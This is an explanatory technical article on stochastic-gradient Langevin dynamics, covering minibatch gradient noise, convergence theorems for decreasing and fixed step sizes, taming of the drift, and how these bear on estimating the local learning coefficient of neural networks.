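# Minibatch gradient noise and the consistency of stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics

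## What is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, and what is it used to estimate?

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is an algorithm for drawing random samples from a probability distribution over the parameters of a statistical model. As in ordinary neural network training, each step computes the gradient of the loss on a minibatch (a small random batch of the data) and moves the parameters a little way downhill. SGLD then adds Gaussian noise scaled to the step size, which keeps the parameters moving through the region where the model fits well instead of settling at one best fit. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) introduced the method for Bayesian statistics on datasets too large for the standard samplers. More recently, researchers have run it around the parameters of trained neural networks to estimate the local learning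 coefficient (LLC), a measure of how fast the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks around a solution.

The theory behind Langevin sampling assumes exact gradients. A minibatch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient, and this noise adds to the noise that the algorithm injects deliberately. Depending on the step size and batch size, the extra noise can be negligible or can dominate everything else.

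### From the posterior to a noisy gradient step

Suppose a model with parameters w assigns probability p(x | w) to a data point x, and there are n data points. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior density φ(w), which encodes how plausible each parameter is before any data arrive, and reweights it by how well each parameter fits. The result is the posterior

π(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)), with Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | w),

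where Lₙ is the average loss over the data. Predictions and uncertainties then become averages over π. With more than a handful of parameters nobody can compute such averages on a grid, so statisticians draw samples from π and average over those. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual family of methods, produces the samples with a random walk whose long-run distribution is the one they want, the target distribution.

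Langevin methods take their random walk from physics. The Langevin diffusion is the continuous-time process

dw = ½ ∇log π(w) dt + dB,

where B is Brownian motion, which over a time Δt moves each coordinate by an independent Gaussian amount of variance Δt. The first term pushes the parameters towards high probability and the second scatters them. The two balance exactly at π. The textbook by Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024), *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*, shows this in one dimension with a short calculation. Take any smooth function h that vanishes outside a bounded interval. From a starting point w, the expected value of h changes at the rate ½(log π)′h′ + ½h″. Averaging this rate over starting points drawn from π gives the integral of ½(πh′)′, which is zero. So if the parameters start out distributed as π, no such average ever moves, and the distribution stays put.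 The calculation uses only the gradient of log π, so the normalizing constant of the posterior, usually impossible to compute, drops out.

A computer has to follow the diffusion in finite steps. The simplest scheme holds the gradient fixed for a stretch of time ε:

w′ = w + (ε/2) ∇log π(w) + √ε ξ, with ξ a standard Gaussian vector.

This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. Holding the gradient fixed during each step causes a discretization error, because the true gradient changes as the position changes. For a one-dimensional Gaussian target with variance s², the formulas in the review by Nemeth and Fearnhead (2019), *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*, imply that the chain settles at variance s²/(1 − ε/(4s²)), which is slightly larger than s² even though every gradient is exact.

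The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes this error by treating each step as a proposal and accepting it with a probability that depends on the ratio π(w′)/π(w) and on how likely the reverse step would have been. Since log π is a sum over all n data points, each acceptance test requires a full pass over the data. The exact gradient requires one too, so dropping the test alone saves only roughly half the work per step, according to Fearnhead and colleagues. The unadjusted algorithm is therefore worth its bias only when the computing budget is small.

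SGLD drops the test and the exact gradient together. With L_m(w) for the average loss on a fresh minibatch of m data points, its update is

w′ = w + (ε/2) [∇log φ(w) − n ∇L_m(w)] + √ε ξ.

The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, and the computation per step no longer grows with n. The difference between the two gradients at the same parameter is the gradient noise. If n∇L_m has variance V in some direction, gradient noise adds (ε/2)²V to the variance of a step in that direction, while the injected noise √ε ξ adds ε. The noise ratio is the first contribution divided by the second, or εV/4. This ratio shrinks with the step size, and Welling and Teh start from this fact to argue that SGLD with steps decreasing to zero samples from the true posterior.

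### Two ways of writing the same step

Much of the literature writes the update differently. In the other convention the drift carries the whole step size and the noise carries the square root of twice the step:

w′ = w + η ∇log π(w) + √(2η) ξ.

Setting η = ε/2 turns one formula into the other. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) uses the η form. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes the matching diffusion, with drift ∇log π and noise √2 dB, which is the Langevin diffusion above run at twice the speed. A step size of 10⁻⁷ in the first convention is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the second. Using a step size from one convention in the other without converting it doubles or halves both the actual step and the noise ratio.

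Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) use both conventions in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They write SGLD with drift ε/2 and noise variance ε, but their formula for MALA's acceptance probability assumes drift ε and noise variance 2ε, so anyone using it has to halve ε in the formula before applying it to their sampler. To check the step size, they recommend computing this probability on a fraction of the steps, without rejecting any, and aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. An average below that range means the step is too large, so the paper's advice to increase it in that case is backwards.

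### Three ways for a chain to be wrong

An SGLD chain can miss its target because its steps are finite, because its gradients are noisy, or because it has not run long enough. Nemeth and Fearnhead present a bound, due to Dalalyan and Karagulyan, that keeps these apart. It holds for targets with a single peak whose log-density has curvature bounded above and below. Up to constants, after K steps

distance to target ≤ (1 − aε)ᴷ × (initial distance) + C₁√(εd) + C₂σ√(εd).

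The distance is the Wasserstein-2 distance, roughly the root-mean-square distance one would have to move the samples to turn one distribution into the other. Here d is the number of parameters, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimate, and a, C₁ and C₂ are constants of the problem.

Only the first term depends on K, so running the chain longer doesn't reduce the other two. The first term measures how much the starting point still affects the chain, and it decays exponentially. The C₁ term is the discretization error and would remain with exact gradients. The C₂ term comes from gradient noise and vanishes when σ is zero, and it is the only term that a larger batch reduces. A smaller step reduces both the C₁ and C₂ terms, but halving ε doubles the number of steps needed to follow the diffusion equally far. The bound doesn't include the sampling variability of averages from a short chain.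 These averages vary widely even if the chain starts in the right distribution, because successive samples are strongly correlated.

The bound is more useful for understanding the structure of the error than for estimating its size in a real network. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, reviewed the existing guarantees for SGLD and found that they require limits on how fast the gradient can grow, which neural networks probably violate. Their test case is the deep linear network, a product of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. With N layers, its squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient grows faster than linearly when N is above one. Earlier theorems show that finite-step Langevin chains can then diverge even with exact gradients.

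The two-parameter loss u²v² is enough to show the mechanism. When the loss is weighted by a factor t in the exponent of the target, each exact-gradient step multiplies u by 1 − εtv² before the noise is added. Once v² exceeds 2/(εt), the step changes the sign of u and moves it farther from zero. A chain that stays close to its starting point may never reach such large values of v², which is one reason to sample locally.

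### The local learning coefficient

The LLC belongs to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter values give the same predictions. Around a trained solution, the parameters can usually change in some directions without affecting the loss, so the classical formulas, which assume an isolated, bowl-shaped minimum, fail there.

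Lau and colleagues define the coefficient by counting volume. Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, the expected loss on fresh data. Within a small ball around w*, let V(τ) be the volume of parameters whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than τ. As τ goes to zero,

V(τ) ≈ c τ^λ (log 1/τ)^(k−1),

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the LLC and the whole number k is its multiplicity. In terms of information, when k = 1, halving an already small tolerance τ costs λ more bits to specify a point in the low-loss set.

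The losses u² + v² and u²v² both have two parameters but different values of λ. The first is a bowl, and the region where its loss is below τ is a disc of area πτ, so λ = 1. This is the regular case, where λ is half the number of parameters whatever the curvature. The second loss is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross around them. When u and v are both restricted to lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 4√τ(1 + ½ log(1/τ)), so λ = ½ and k = 2, as Levine notes of the same example. At τ = 10⁻⁴, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22. Reducing τ by another factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor, but the cross's area by a factor of only about 7.

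Interest in λ comes from a theorem by Watanabe. Under its conditions, the negative log of the total probability that a Bayesian model gives to its data grows like nLₙ(w*) + λ log n, so λ plays the role that half the parameter count plays in classical model selection. A solution with a lower LLC is simpler in this sense. The theorem concerns Bayesian learning, and whether gradient descent prefers low-LLC solutions in the same way is an open question.

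### Estimating it from sampled losses

Computing λ from its definition requires techniques from algebraic geometry that are infeasible for most networks, but λ can also be estimated by sampling. Suppose one samples parameters w near w* with weight exp(−t × excess loss), where the excess loss is L(w) − L(w*). If the volume of parameters with excess loss below τ grows like τ^λ, the volume at excess loss close to τ is proportional to τ^(λ−1). The sampled excess loss then follows a gamma distribution with density proportional to τ^(λ−1) e^(−tτ). Its mean is λ/t, so multiplying the average excess loss by t gives λ.

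Lau and colleagues turn this into a practical procedure. Their target distribution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The inverse temperature β weakens the pull of the data when it is below one, a change that statisticians call tempering. The localization strength γ ties the samples to w* with a Gaussian leash, so that the chain measures this solution and not some other one far away. In the SGLD update, nβ∇L_m takes the place of n∇L_m, and γ(w* − w) takes the place of the prior's gradient. The estimator is

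λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

The product nβ, the effective inverse temperature, corresponds to t. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million data points. Watanabe proved that the estimator becomes correct on average as n grows if β is proportional to 1/log n, and that at β = 1/log n the average total loss matches the first two terms of the expansion above. In Lau and colleagues' expansion, the random part of the estimate shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(log n).

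Watanabe's theorem assumes that the samples stay inside a fixed bounded neighbourhood. A Gaussian penalty of strength γ discourages samples from moving far away but sets no fixed boundary, and Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that this departs from the theory. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the penalty gives the same result under suitable conditions on γ, but they neither prove this nor specify the conditions.

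The strength of the localizing term, γ, sets how flat a direction must be to contribute almost nothing to the estimate. With a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature c, where the loss is ½cw², contributes ½ × nβc/(nβc + γ). At nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, directions with curvature much greater than 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ contribute nearly ½ each, and those with much smaller curvature contribute almost nothing.

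In degenerate cases the leash and the finite temperature matter more. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out the case of u²v² exactly for a Gaussian leash. At nβ = 10,000 and γ = ¼, a perfect sampler would return about 0.43, while the true LLC is 0.5. The gap shrinks only logarithmically as nβ/γ² grows, so raising nβ to 100 million would still give only about 0.46. This gap is the difference between the average that the estimator approximates and the limit that defines λ, and is not due to sampling error.

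Practitioners mostly tune the sampler's settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which estimates a related quantity from the same kind of samples, swept step size, nβ and γ over logarithmic grids until the chains were stable. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) sampled the same localized target on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) measured one trained model repeatedly, varying only the sampler, and found that the estimated LLC changed steadily with the logarithm of γ at every step size tried. It advises comparing estimates only when these settings are the same. An LLC estimate in a large network is best read as a relative value.

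Researchers can check the absolute values of estimated learning coefficients in one setting, deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi derived the exact values. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates tracked these values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Their largest runs used a million data points and took 50,000 steps with batches of 500. This amounted to 25 passes over the data, whereas the same number of steps with exact gradients would have taken 50,000 passes.

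The three sampling errors carry over to the estimate. A chain that has run too briefly gives too low a value, because it starts at w*, where the loss is lowest, and has not had time to reach its long-run loss. Lau and colleagues discard the first 90 percent of each chain for this reason. On a quadratic loss, discretization makes the estimate too high, because the chain spreads too widely. For the loss u², whose true LLC is ½, the estimate from an exact-gradient chain settles at almost exactly ½/(1 − εnβ/2). Cai's simulations agree with this formula. They gave 0.5275 ± 0.0061 at εnβ = 0.1, where the formula gives 0.526, and 0.5549 ± 0.0040 at εnβ = 0.2, where it gives 0.556. No such formula exists for singular losses, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the step-size-dependent bias of the SGLD estimator as an open problem. Gradient noise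 also shifts the estimate.

### Where the minibatches come in

The estimator uses minibatches in two ways. Their gradients move the chain, so gradient noise affects which parameters the chain visits. Their losses are also averaged to form the estimate. Computing Lₙ on all the data at every step would lose the computational advantage of minibatches, so Lau and colleagues record the minibatch loss L_m(w), which the gradient computation has already produced. The difference between L_m(w) and Lₙ(w) at the same parameter is the evaluation noise, which affects the recorded losses but not the chain's path.

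Lau and colleagues' algorithm uses each minibatch both to measure the loss and to update the parameters. It records the loss before the update, so a freshly drawn batch has not influenced the parameters at which its loss is measured, and the estimate is correct on average. In practice, they shuffle the data once and split it into consecutive batches, which weakens this independence when the chain returns to a batch it has already used.

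The gradient and the recorded loss can be computed on different batches. Cai gives them separate batch sizes and independent random draws. In the toy experiments, Cai isolates evaluation noise by running chains on exact gradients and adding noise to the recorded losses. The final multiplication by nβ magnifies either kind of error. At nβ = 72,000, an error of 0.0001 in the average loss changes the estimated LLC by about 7.

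## Why does shrinking the step size make minibatch noise harmless?

The variance of the minibatch gradient noise divided by that of the injected noise is εV/4, where ε is the step size and V is the variance of the scaled minibatch gradient n∇L_m. This ratio falls in proportion to the step size. Welling and Teh argued that if the step size keeps falling, the injected noise eventually becomes much larger than the gradient noise, and the algorithm turns into ordinary Langevin sampling.

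But smaller steps also mean more steps over the same diffusion time, so more minibatches contribute noise. The argument works only if the total noise still falls as the step size shrinks.

### Adding up the noise over many steps

Suppose a chain takes J steps of size ε, covering a time s = Jε so short that the full gradient hardly changes. The injected noise adds a total variance of s, whatever the step size. If the batches are independent and the minibatch gradient has variance V, the gradient noise adds J(ε/2)²V = sεV/4, which shrinks in proportion to ε. With V = 4,000 and s = 0.01, a single step of size 0.01 adds a gradient-noise variance of 0.1, ten times the injected variance, while a thousand steps of size 10⁻⁵ add 0.0001, a hundredth of the injected variance.

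The noise averages out because the J steps use J different batches at almost the same parameter. Together they estimate the gradient about as well as a single batch of Jm data points. Since V is proportional to 1/m, the total gradient noise depends on the step size and batch size only through ε/m. Halving the step size therefore reduces it exactly as much as doubling the batch size, and either change doubles the number of data points the chain processes per unit of time.

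Welling and Teh apply this reasoning to a schedule of falling steps. They require the steps to have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one, and suggest steps proportional to (b + k)^(−a) with a between ½ and 1. Because the sum is infinite, one can cut the schedule into blocks whose steps each add up to about the same small number ε₀. Later blocks contain more and smaller steps. In every block the injected noise has a standard deviation of √ε₀, while the standard deviation of the gradient noise is about half of √(V × sum of squared steps), which tends to zero. The states at the ends of the blocks then resemble a Langevin chain with exact gradients and step size ε₀. Welling and Teh conclude that the chain converges to the posterior. They also note that the rejection rate of a Metropolis test would tend to zero as the steps shrink, so they leave the test out.

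They call this an "intuitive argument", and it has gaps. Their error term for a block is of order ε₀, the same order as the gradient step, but it needs to be much smaller than that step. This gap is easy to close if the gradient changes smoothly, because it then changes by about √ε₀ within a block, which reduces the error to order ε₀^(3/2). But a Langevin chain with step size ε₀ still has discretization error, so ε₀ must also go to zero. The argument also doesn't rule out the chain reaching regions where the gradient, or its noise, is enormous.

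### The sampling threshold

In practice one wants to know when the step has become small enough. Let c be the largest variance, over all directions, of the gradients of individual data points. Then V is at most n²c/m, and Welling and Teh's condition for being in the sampling phase is

εn²c/(4m) ≪ 1.

The left side is the noise ratio in the direction where it is largest. They estimate c from the spread of gradients within the current minibatch, and they advise collecting samples only after the ratio has dropped well below one. They also give a version that uses a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the parameters so that one step size suits all directions.

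Keeping the noise ratio small requires small steps, which make the chain slow. In a regular model that fits its data, n times the covariance of the single-point gradients approximates the Fisher information, whose inverse approximates the posterior covariance. A chain with noise ratio r therefore has a step size of about 4rm/n times the smallest posterior variance. The Langevin diffusion needs a time of about 2s² to lose most of its correlation with its starting point in a direction of variance s². In the narrowest direction, this takes n/(2rm) steps, or 1/(2r) passes through the data. At r = 0.01 that is 50 passes, and wider directions take longer in proportion to their variance. Welling and Teh give the rougher figure of n/m steps, or one pass, and concede that the method is "not a silver bullet".

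### The mixture experiment

Welling and Teh's main test of whether the samples have the right distribution uses a model with two parameters. Each data point comes with equal probability from a Gaussian centred at w₁ or from one centred at w₁ + w₂, both with variance 2. The priors on w₁ and w₂ are Gaussians with variances 10 and 1. They drew 100 points with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The posterior has one peak there and another at w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, because swapping the two components gives the same predictions.

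Welling and Teh ran SGLD with one data point per batch for 10,000 sweeps through the data, or a million steps. The step size fell from 0.01 to 0.0001 with decay exponent 0.55. When plotted, the samples closely matched the true posterior, including both peaks. The measured variance of the gradient noise was larger than that of the injected noise at first, and smaller later.

By a rough calculation, the gradient of one data point with respect to w₁ has a variance of about 0.45 near the true parameters, so V is about 4,500. The ratio of gradient noise variance to injected noise variance then starts near 11, falls below one after about 2 percent of the run and ends near 0.11. Most of the run is therefore in the sampling phase. The gradient noise that remained there made no visible difference, but Welling and Teh give no numerical measure of the remaining error. In a separate run with steps falling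 from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸, the average rejection probability fell towards zero, as they had predicted.

With falling steps, successive samples become more and more alike, so a plain average gives too much weight to a long, highly correlated tail. Welling and Teh instead weight each sample by its step size:

estimate of the average of f = Σ εₖf(wₖ) / Σ εₖ.

Each sample is then weighted by the diffusion time it represents. But the largest weights fall on the earliest samples, where gradient noise is worst. In the mixture run, the 2 percent of steps before the crossover carry about 15 percent of the total weight, which is a good reason to apply the threshold before averaging.

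### From heuristic to theorem

Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, replaced the block argument with a proof. They require only that the steps decrease to zero and have an infinite sum, which is a weaker condition than the 2011 one. The sum must be infinite because otherwise the chain would simulate the diffusion for only a finite time, and its starting point would always matter.

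The remaining conditions keep the chain from escaping. They involve a Lyapunov function G(w), a kind of energy that is at least one everywhere and tends to infinity far from the centre. It must have bounded second derivatives, so it can grow no faster than quadratically. Writing H(w) for the error of the minibatch estimate of ∇log π(w), Teh and colleagues require, for some constants C, a, b > 0 and some p ≥ 2:

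- moment bound: the average of ‖H(w)‖^(2p) is at most C G(w)^p;
- growth bound: ‖∇G(w)‖² + ‖∇log π(w)‖² ≤ C G(w);
- drift condition: ½⟨∇G(w), ∇log π(w)⟩ ≤ −aG(w) + b.

The drift condition means that, far from the centre, the gradient lowers the energy at a rate proportional to the energy. The other two conditions keep the gradient and its noise from growing faster than linearly with distance, which limits how much a finite step can raise the energy. Over one step, the drift lowers the expected energy by at least aεG − bε, while the finite step size raises it by at most a constant times ε²G + ε. Once ε is small, the decrease exceeds the increase for large G, so the expected energy stays bounded throughout the infinite run.

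A Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance s² satisfies the drift condition with G = 1 + (w − μ)²/(2s²). The left side of the condition equals (1 − G)/s², so a = b = 1/s². If the data are also Gaussian with known variance, the gradient noise doesn't depend on w, so the moment bound follows immediately.

The proof then uses the generator, the operator that gives the rate at which the diffusion changes the expected value of a smooth function f:

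𝒜f = ½⟨∇log π, ∇f⟩ + ½Δf,

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives. As in the one-dimensional calculation, the average of 𝒜f under π is zero for every smooth f that vanishes outside a bounded region. Under the conditions above, π is also the only distribution with this property. So it is enough to show that the step-weighted samples also give 𝒜f an average of zero in the limit.

For one SGLD step from wₖ, a Taylor expansion gives

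expected change in f = ε𝒜f(wₖ) + remainder.

To first order in the step size ε, only the mean of the minibatch gradient matters, and this equals the exact gradient. Gradient noise first appears in the second-order term, where it contributes an amount of order ε²V. Teh and colleagues bound the whole remainder by a constant times ε^(3/2).

We now sum over all steps and divide by the total time T = Σ εₖ. The changes in f add up to the difference between its last and first values, which is bounded and so tends to zero after division by T. The random departures from the expected changes have a total variance of order T, so they also tend to zero after division. The sum of the remainders, divided by T, is at most a constant times Σ εₖ^(3/2)/Σ εₖ. This ratio is a weighted average of √εₖ, and it tends to zero because the step sizes do. Therefore the weighted average of 𝒜f tends to zero. Since the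 energy bound prevents probability from escaping to infinity, the weighted samples converge to π.

The result is a strong law of large numbers, in which the step-weighted average of a function converges to its posterior average with probability one. The function may be unbounded, provided it grows more slowly than G^(p/2). This matters for the local learning coefficient because the loss is unbounded. A quadratic loss grows like G, so the theorem covers it if the moment bound holds for some p above 2. This requires bounding a moment of the gradient noise of order slightly above four.

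The proof assumes a fresh, independent batch at every step, so the theorem doesn't cover batches taken from a random partition of the data. Welling and Teh noted that the noise in such batches would be negatively correlated, but expected this not to change their conclusion.

Teh and colleagues also proved the block picture rigorously for gradients that change at a bounded rate. They divided a fixed stretch of diffusion time into ever finer steps. The mean square of the accumulated gradient noise is at most a constant times the largest step, and as the steps shrink, the whole path of the SGLD chain converges to a path of the Langevin diffusion.

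### The best schedule and its price

Convergence with probability one can still be very slow. To find the speed, Teh and colleagues separate the error of the weighted average into random fluctuation and bias. After K steps with total time T, the fluctuation is of order 1/√T and the bias is of order Σ εₖ²/T. The ratio of bias to fluctuation, Σ εₖ²/√T, determines which of three limits applies:

- If the ratio tends to zero, the error multiplied by √T tends to a Gaussian centred at zero.
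- If it tends to a positive constant, the limit is a Gaussian with a shifted centre.
- If it tends to infinity, the bias dominates, and the error divided by Σ εₖ²/T tends to a fixed number.

For steps proportional to k^(−a), the outcome depends only on a. The slower of the two rates determines the last column of the table.

| Decay exponent a | Fluctuation | Bias | Steps needed for a tenfold smaller error |
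|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | K^(−0.4) | K^(−0.2) | 100,000 times as many |
| 1/3 | K^(−1/3) | K^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 0.55 | K^(−0.225) | K^(−0.45) | about 28,000 times as many |
| 1 | 1/√(log K) | 1/log K | enough to multiply log K by 100 |

The best exponent is a = 1/3, where fluctuation and bias shrink at the same rate and the root-mean-square error is of order K^(−1/3). (The abstract of Teh and colleagues' paper gives this rate for the mean squared error, but the theorem and simulations give K^(−2/3).) They tested exponents from 0.1 to 0.5 on a Gaussian model with 100 data points and batches of 10, using a test function whose true average is zero. The measured mean squared error fell fastest near a = 0.33, at close to the predicted rate of K^(−2/3).

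The best exponent, 1/3, lies outside the range that Welling and Teh allowed, because they required the squared steps to have a finite sum, and the squares of k^(−1/3) have an infinite one. Their requirement comes from optimization, where the parameters must settle at a single point, so the total noise has to be finite. A sampler keeps moving, so its gradient noise only has to become negligible relative to the injected noise, whose total variance is infinite. The block argument doesn't need the requirement either, because the sum of squared steps within a block is at most ε₀ times the largest step, which tends to zero whenever the steps do. The exponent 0.55 used in the mixture experiment satisfies the 2011 requirement, but the sampler converges considerably more slowly with it than with 1/3 in the long run.

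Ordinary Monte Carlo has an error proportional to K^(−1/2) after K samples, so reducing the error tenfold takes only 100 times as many samples. SGLD converges more slowly because its shrinking steps cover less diffusion time. With a = 1/3, a million steps cover a time proportional to 10,000, which limits the accuracy. Minibatches don't cause this slowdown. *Weighted Multilevel Langevin Simulation of Invariant Measures* (2016) describes the same pattern for the standard discretization with exact gradients. If the steps shrink quickly, the error has the fluctuations of the diffusion itself, while if they shrink slowly, bias dominates. The best rate occurs between these cases, where the limiting distribution of the error is a Gaussian with a shifted mean.

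Gradient noise affects the bias constant but not the fluctuation constant, which is the same as for the exact diffusion because the injected noise contributes almost all the randomness over a long run. The bias constant contains the mean square of the minibatch gradient, which includes V, so a larger batch reduces one part of the bias without changing the rate at which the bias shrinks.

Chen, Ding and Carin (2016), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient MCMC Algorithms with High-Order Integrators*, reached the same optimum with a different argument, which also covers samplers with momentum. For SGLD, every exponent a strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies their conditions, and the mean squared error is again of order K^(−2/3) at a = 1/3. At that exponent, the separate term in their bound for the variance of the gradient noise falls like 1/K, faster than the rest of the bound. They assume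 the necessary bounds on the chain's moments instead of deriving them, so their result independently supports the rate but not the stability of the chain.

Pei and Xu (2025), in *Functional central limit theorem for Euler–Maruyama scheme with decreasing step sizes*, proved a central limit theorem for the plain average with exact gradients, for exponents a between ½ and 1. The plain average's error shrinks at the same rate as the weighted average's, but comparing the constants in the two theorems shows that its variance is 1/(1 − a²) times as large. This makes the variance 43 percent larger at a = 0.55 and about five times as large at a = 0.9. The factor is infinite at a = 1, where Pei and Xu conjecture that the plain average has no central limit theorem. Their simulations with 3,000 chains of 100,000 steps agree with the conjecture. The weighted average still has a central limit theorem at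 a = 1, though its error shrinks only like 1/√(log K).

All of these rates describe the limit of infinitely many steps, and Teh and colleagues warn that they may be a poor guide to runs with a limited number of steps. When Chen and colleagues simulated a sampler with momentum, schedules that decayed more slowly than the theoretical optimum reduced the error faster at first, and the optimal schedule overtook them only later. They also found that a fixed step, chosen in advance to suit the length of the run, achieves the same rate as the best decreasing schedule. Shrinking the steps therefore doesn't improve the rate if the length of the run is known beforehand, although a fixed-step chain keeps a bias however long it continues.

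### Do the assumptions hold for a degenerate loss?

The two-parameter loss u²v² is about the simplest test of whether this theory applies to singular models. With effective inverse temperature t and no localizing term, the log-density is −tu²v², and its gradient is zero everywhere on the axis v = 0. The left side of the drift condition is therefore zero along that axis for any choice of G, while the right side tends to minus infinity, so the condition fails. It should fail, because exp(−tu²v²) has an infinite integral over the plane and there is no distribution to sample.

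A Gaussian tether of strength γ adds −(γ/2)(u² + v²) to the log-density and makes the integral finite. With G = 1 + u² + v², the left side of the drift condition becomes

−4tu²v² − γ(u² + v²) ≤ −γG + γ,

so the condition now holds with a = b = γ. The growth bound doesn't. On the diagonal u = v = r, the squared length of the gradient grows like 8t²r⁶, and G can grow no faster than r². No other choice of G helps, because the limit on its second derivatives always restricts it to quadratic growth. The moment bound usually fails as well. In a regression model with output uvx, for example, the gradient of a single example's loss grows cubically too, and so do the differences between examples.

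Deep linear networks with more than one layer fail the growth bound for the same reason, as Hitchcock and Hoogland showed. The bound's failure can reflect real instability as well as a limit of the proof. Teh and colleagues point to the density exp(−w⁴), for which the discretized diffusion can overshoot by larger and larger amounts on alternating sides of zero. The chain can also diverge for the tethered u²v², even when the steps shrink. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, the chain has a positive, if tiny, probability of landing far out on the diagonal early in the run. From there each overshoot is much larger than the last, and the distance grows far faster than steps of the form k^(−a) can shrink. Convergence with probability one is therefore false for this target, even with exact gradients.

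In a real run with t = 72,000 and a fixed step of 10⁻⁷, overshooting along the axis u = 0 begins where v² exceeds 2/(εt), at v ≈ 17. The injected noise moves v by only about 0.07 in 50,000 steps, so a chain this short is in no danger of diverging. But it is also much too short to explore the flat direction, and a law of large numbers doesn't describe it. A tether with γ = 1 needs about 20 million steps of this size to settle the spread of v. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open theoretical problem why SGLD gives good local estimates in practice, and the theorems on decreasing step sizes don't solve it.

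### Taming the drift

One remedy is to change the algorithm so that it cannot overshoot. Taming divides the drift by a factor that is close to one where the gradient is moderate and large where the gradient is large. Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Envelopes for Tamed SGLD*, study updates of the form

w′ = w + (ε/2) ĝ(w)/(1 + ε^q A(w)) + √ε ξ,

where ĝ is the minibatch estimate of ∇log π, q lies between 0 and ½, and A grows as fast as the slope of the gradient. (Their step-size convention differs from this one by a constant, which A can absorb.) For the tethered u²v², A can be a multiple of 1 + u² + v². Dividing a cubic drift by a quadratic factor leaves linear growth, which is what the stability argument needs. As the step shrinks, the factor tends to one at any fixed point, so the original drift returns.

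Zhou and Chen mainly warn about the choice of A. Some methods divide each minibatch gradient by a factor computed from its own size. The consistency proof requires gradient noise to have no first-order effect, and this division breaks that property. In Zhou and Chen's example, a gradient estimate is 0 or 2μ with equal probability, so its mean is μ. Dividing each value g by 1 + λg gives an average of μ/(1 + 2λμ), whereas dividing the exact gradient the same way gives μ/(1 + λμ). With μ = 1 and λ = 0.1, these are 0.83 and 0.91. To first order in λ, the shift is λ times the variance of the gradient noise, and in several dimensions it can also change the direction of the average step. If A depends only on the current parameters, the tamed minibatch gradient remains an unbiased estimate of the tamed full gradient.

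With such an A, Zhou and Chen recover two of the missing guarantees for gradients that grow polynomially. For every small enough fixed step size, the chain's moments stay bounded, so it has at least one invariant distribution. As the step size tends to zero, these distributions converge to the target for any fixed batch size, even a single data point. Averages of functions with polynomial growth, such as the loss, also converge.

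The tethered u²v² still narrowly fails to meet their conditions. If the slope of the gradient grows like distance to the power r, the conditions require an inward pull ⟨w, ∇log π(w)⟩ that grows like distance to the power r + 2 in every direction. Here r = 2, so the pull must be fourth-order. But along the axes u²v² contributes nothing, so the only pull is the second-order one from the Gaussian tether.

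Adding a small multiple of (u² + v²)² to the tether would repair this but would slightly change the target. Work on neural networks has taken the same approach. According to the survey of earlier results in *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026), TUSLA, a tamed version of SGLD, adds a higher-order regularization term for this purpose, and its distance to the target shrinks like the fourth root of the step size. A deep linear network with N layers has a loss of degree 2N, so the extra term would also need degree 2N. *Tamed Langevin sampling under weaker conditions* (2024) requires only a weaker inward pull. It assumes instead that the target satisfies a Poincaré inequality, which guarantees that the continuous diffusion approaches the target exponentially fast. However, its algorithms use exact gradients.

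Zhou and Chen's convergence theorem also takes its limits in a different order from the theorem of Teh and colleagues, which shrinks the steps within a single run. Zhou and Chen let the chain run forever at one step size, then make the step smaller. For any fixed step size, their bound on the remaining bias has one term for discretization, one for the taming factor and one proportional to ε times the variance of the gradient noise.

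## What does SGLD converge to when the step size stays fixed?

Most users of SGLD never let the step size fall to zero, because a chain with shrinking steps gets slower the longer it runs. With steps proportional to k^(−1/3), the best schedule in theory, the millionth step is a hundredth the size of the first, so the chain needs a hundred times as many minibatches to cover the same diffusion time. Sekkat and Stoltz (2023), in *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics*, point out that on a fixed computing budget the slowdown can leave averages with a large variance. The problem is worst when the posterior has several peaks and the chain rarely crosses between them. According to Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, a common compromise is to let the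 steps shrink only up to a point. Others keep the step fixed from the start, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* does for its estimators of the learning coefficient.

### Why the chain has its own invariant distribution

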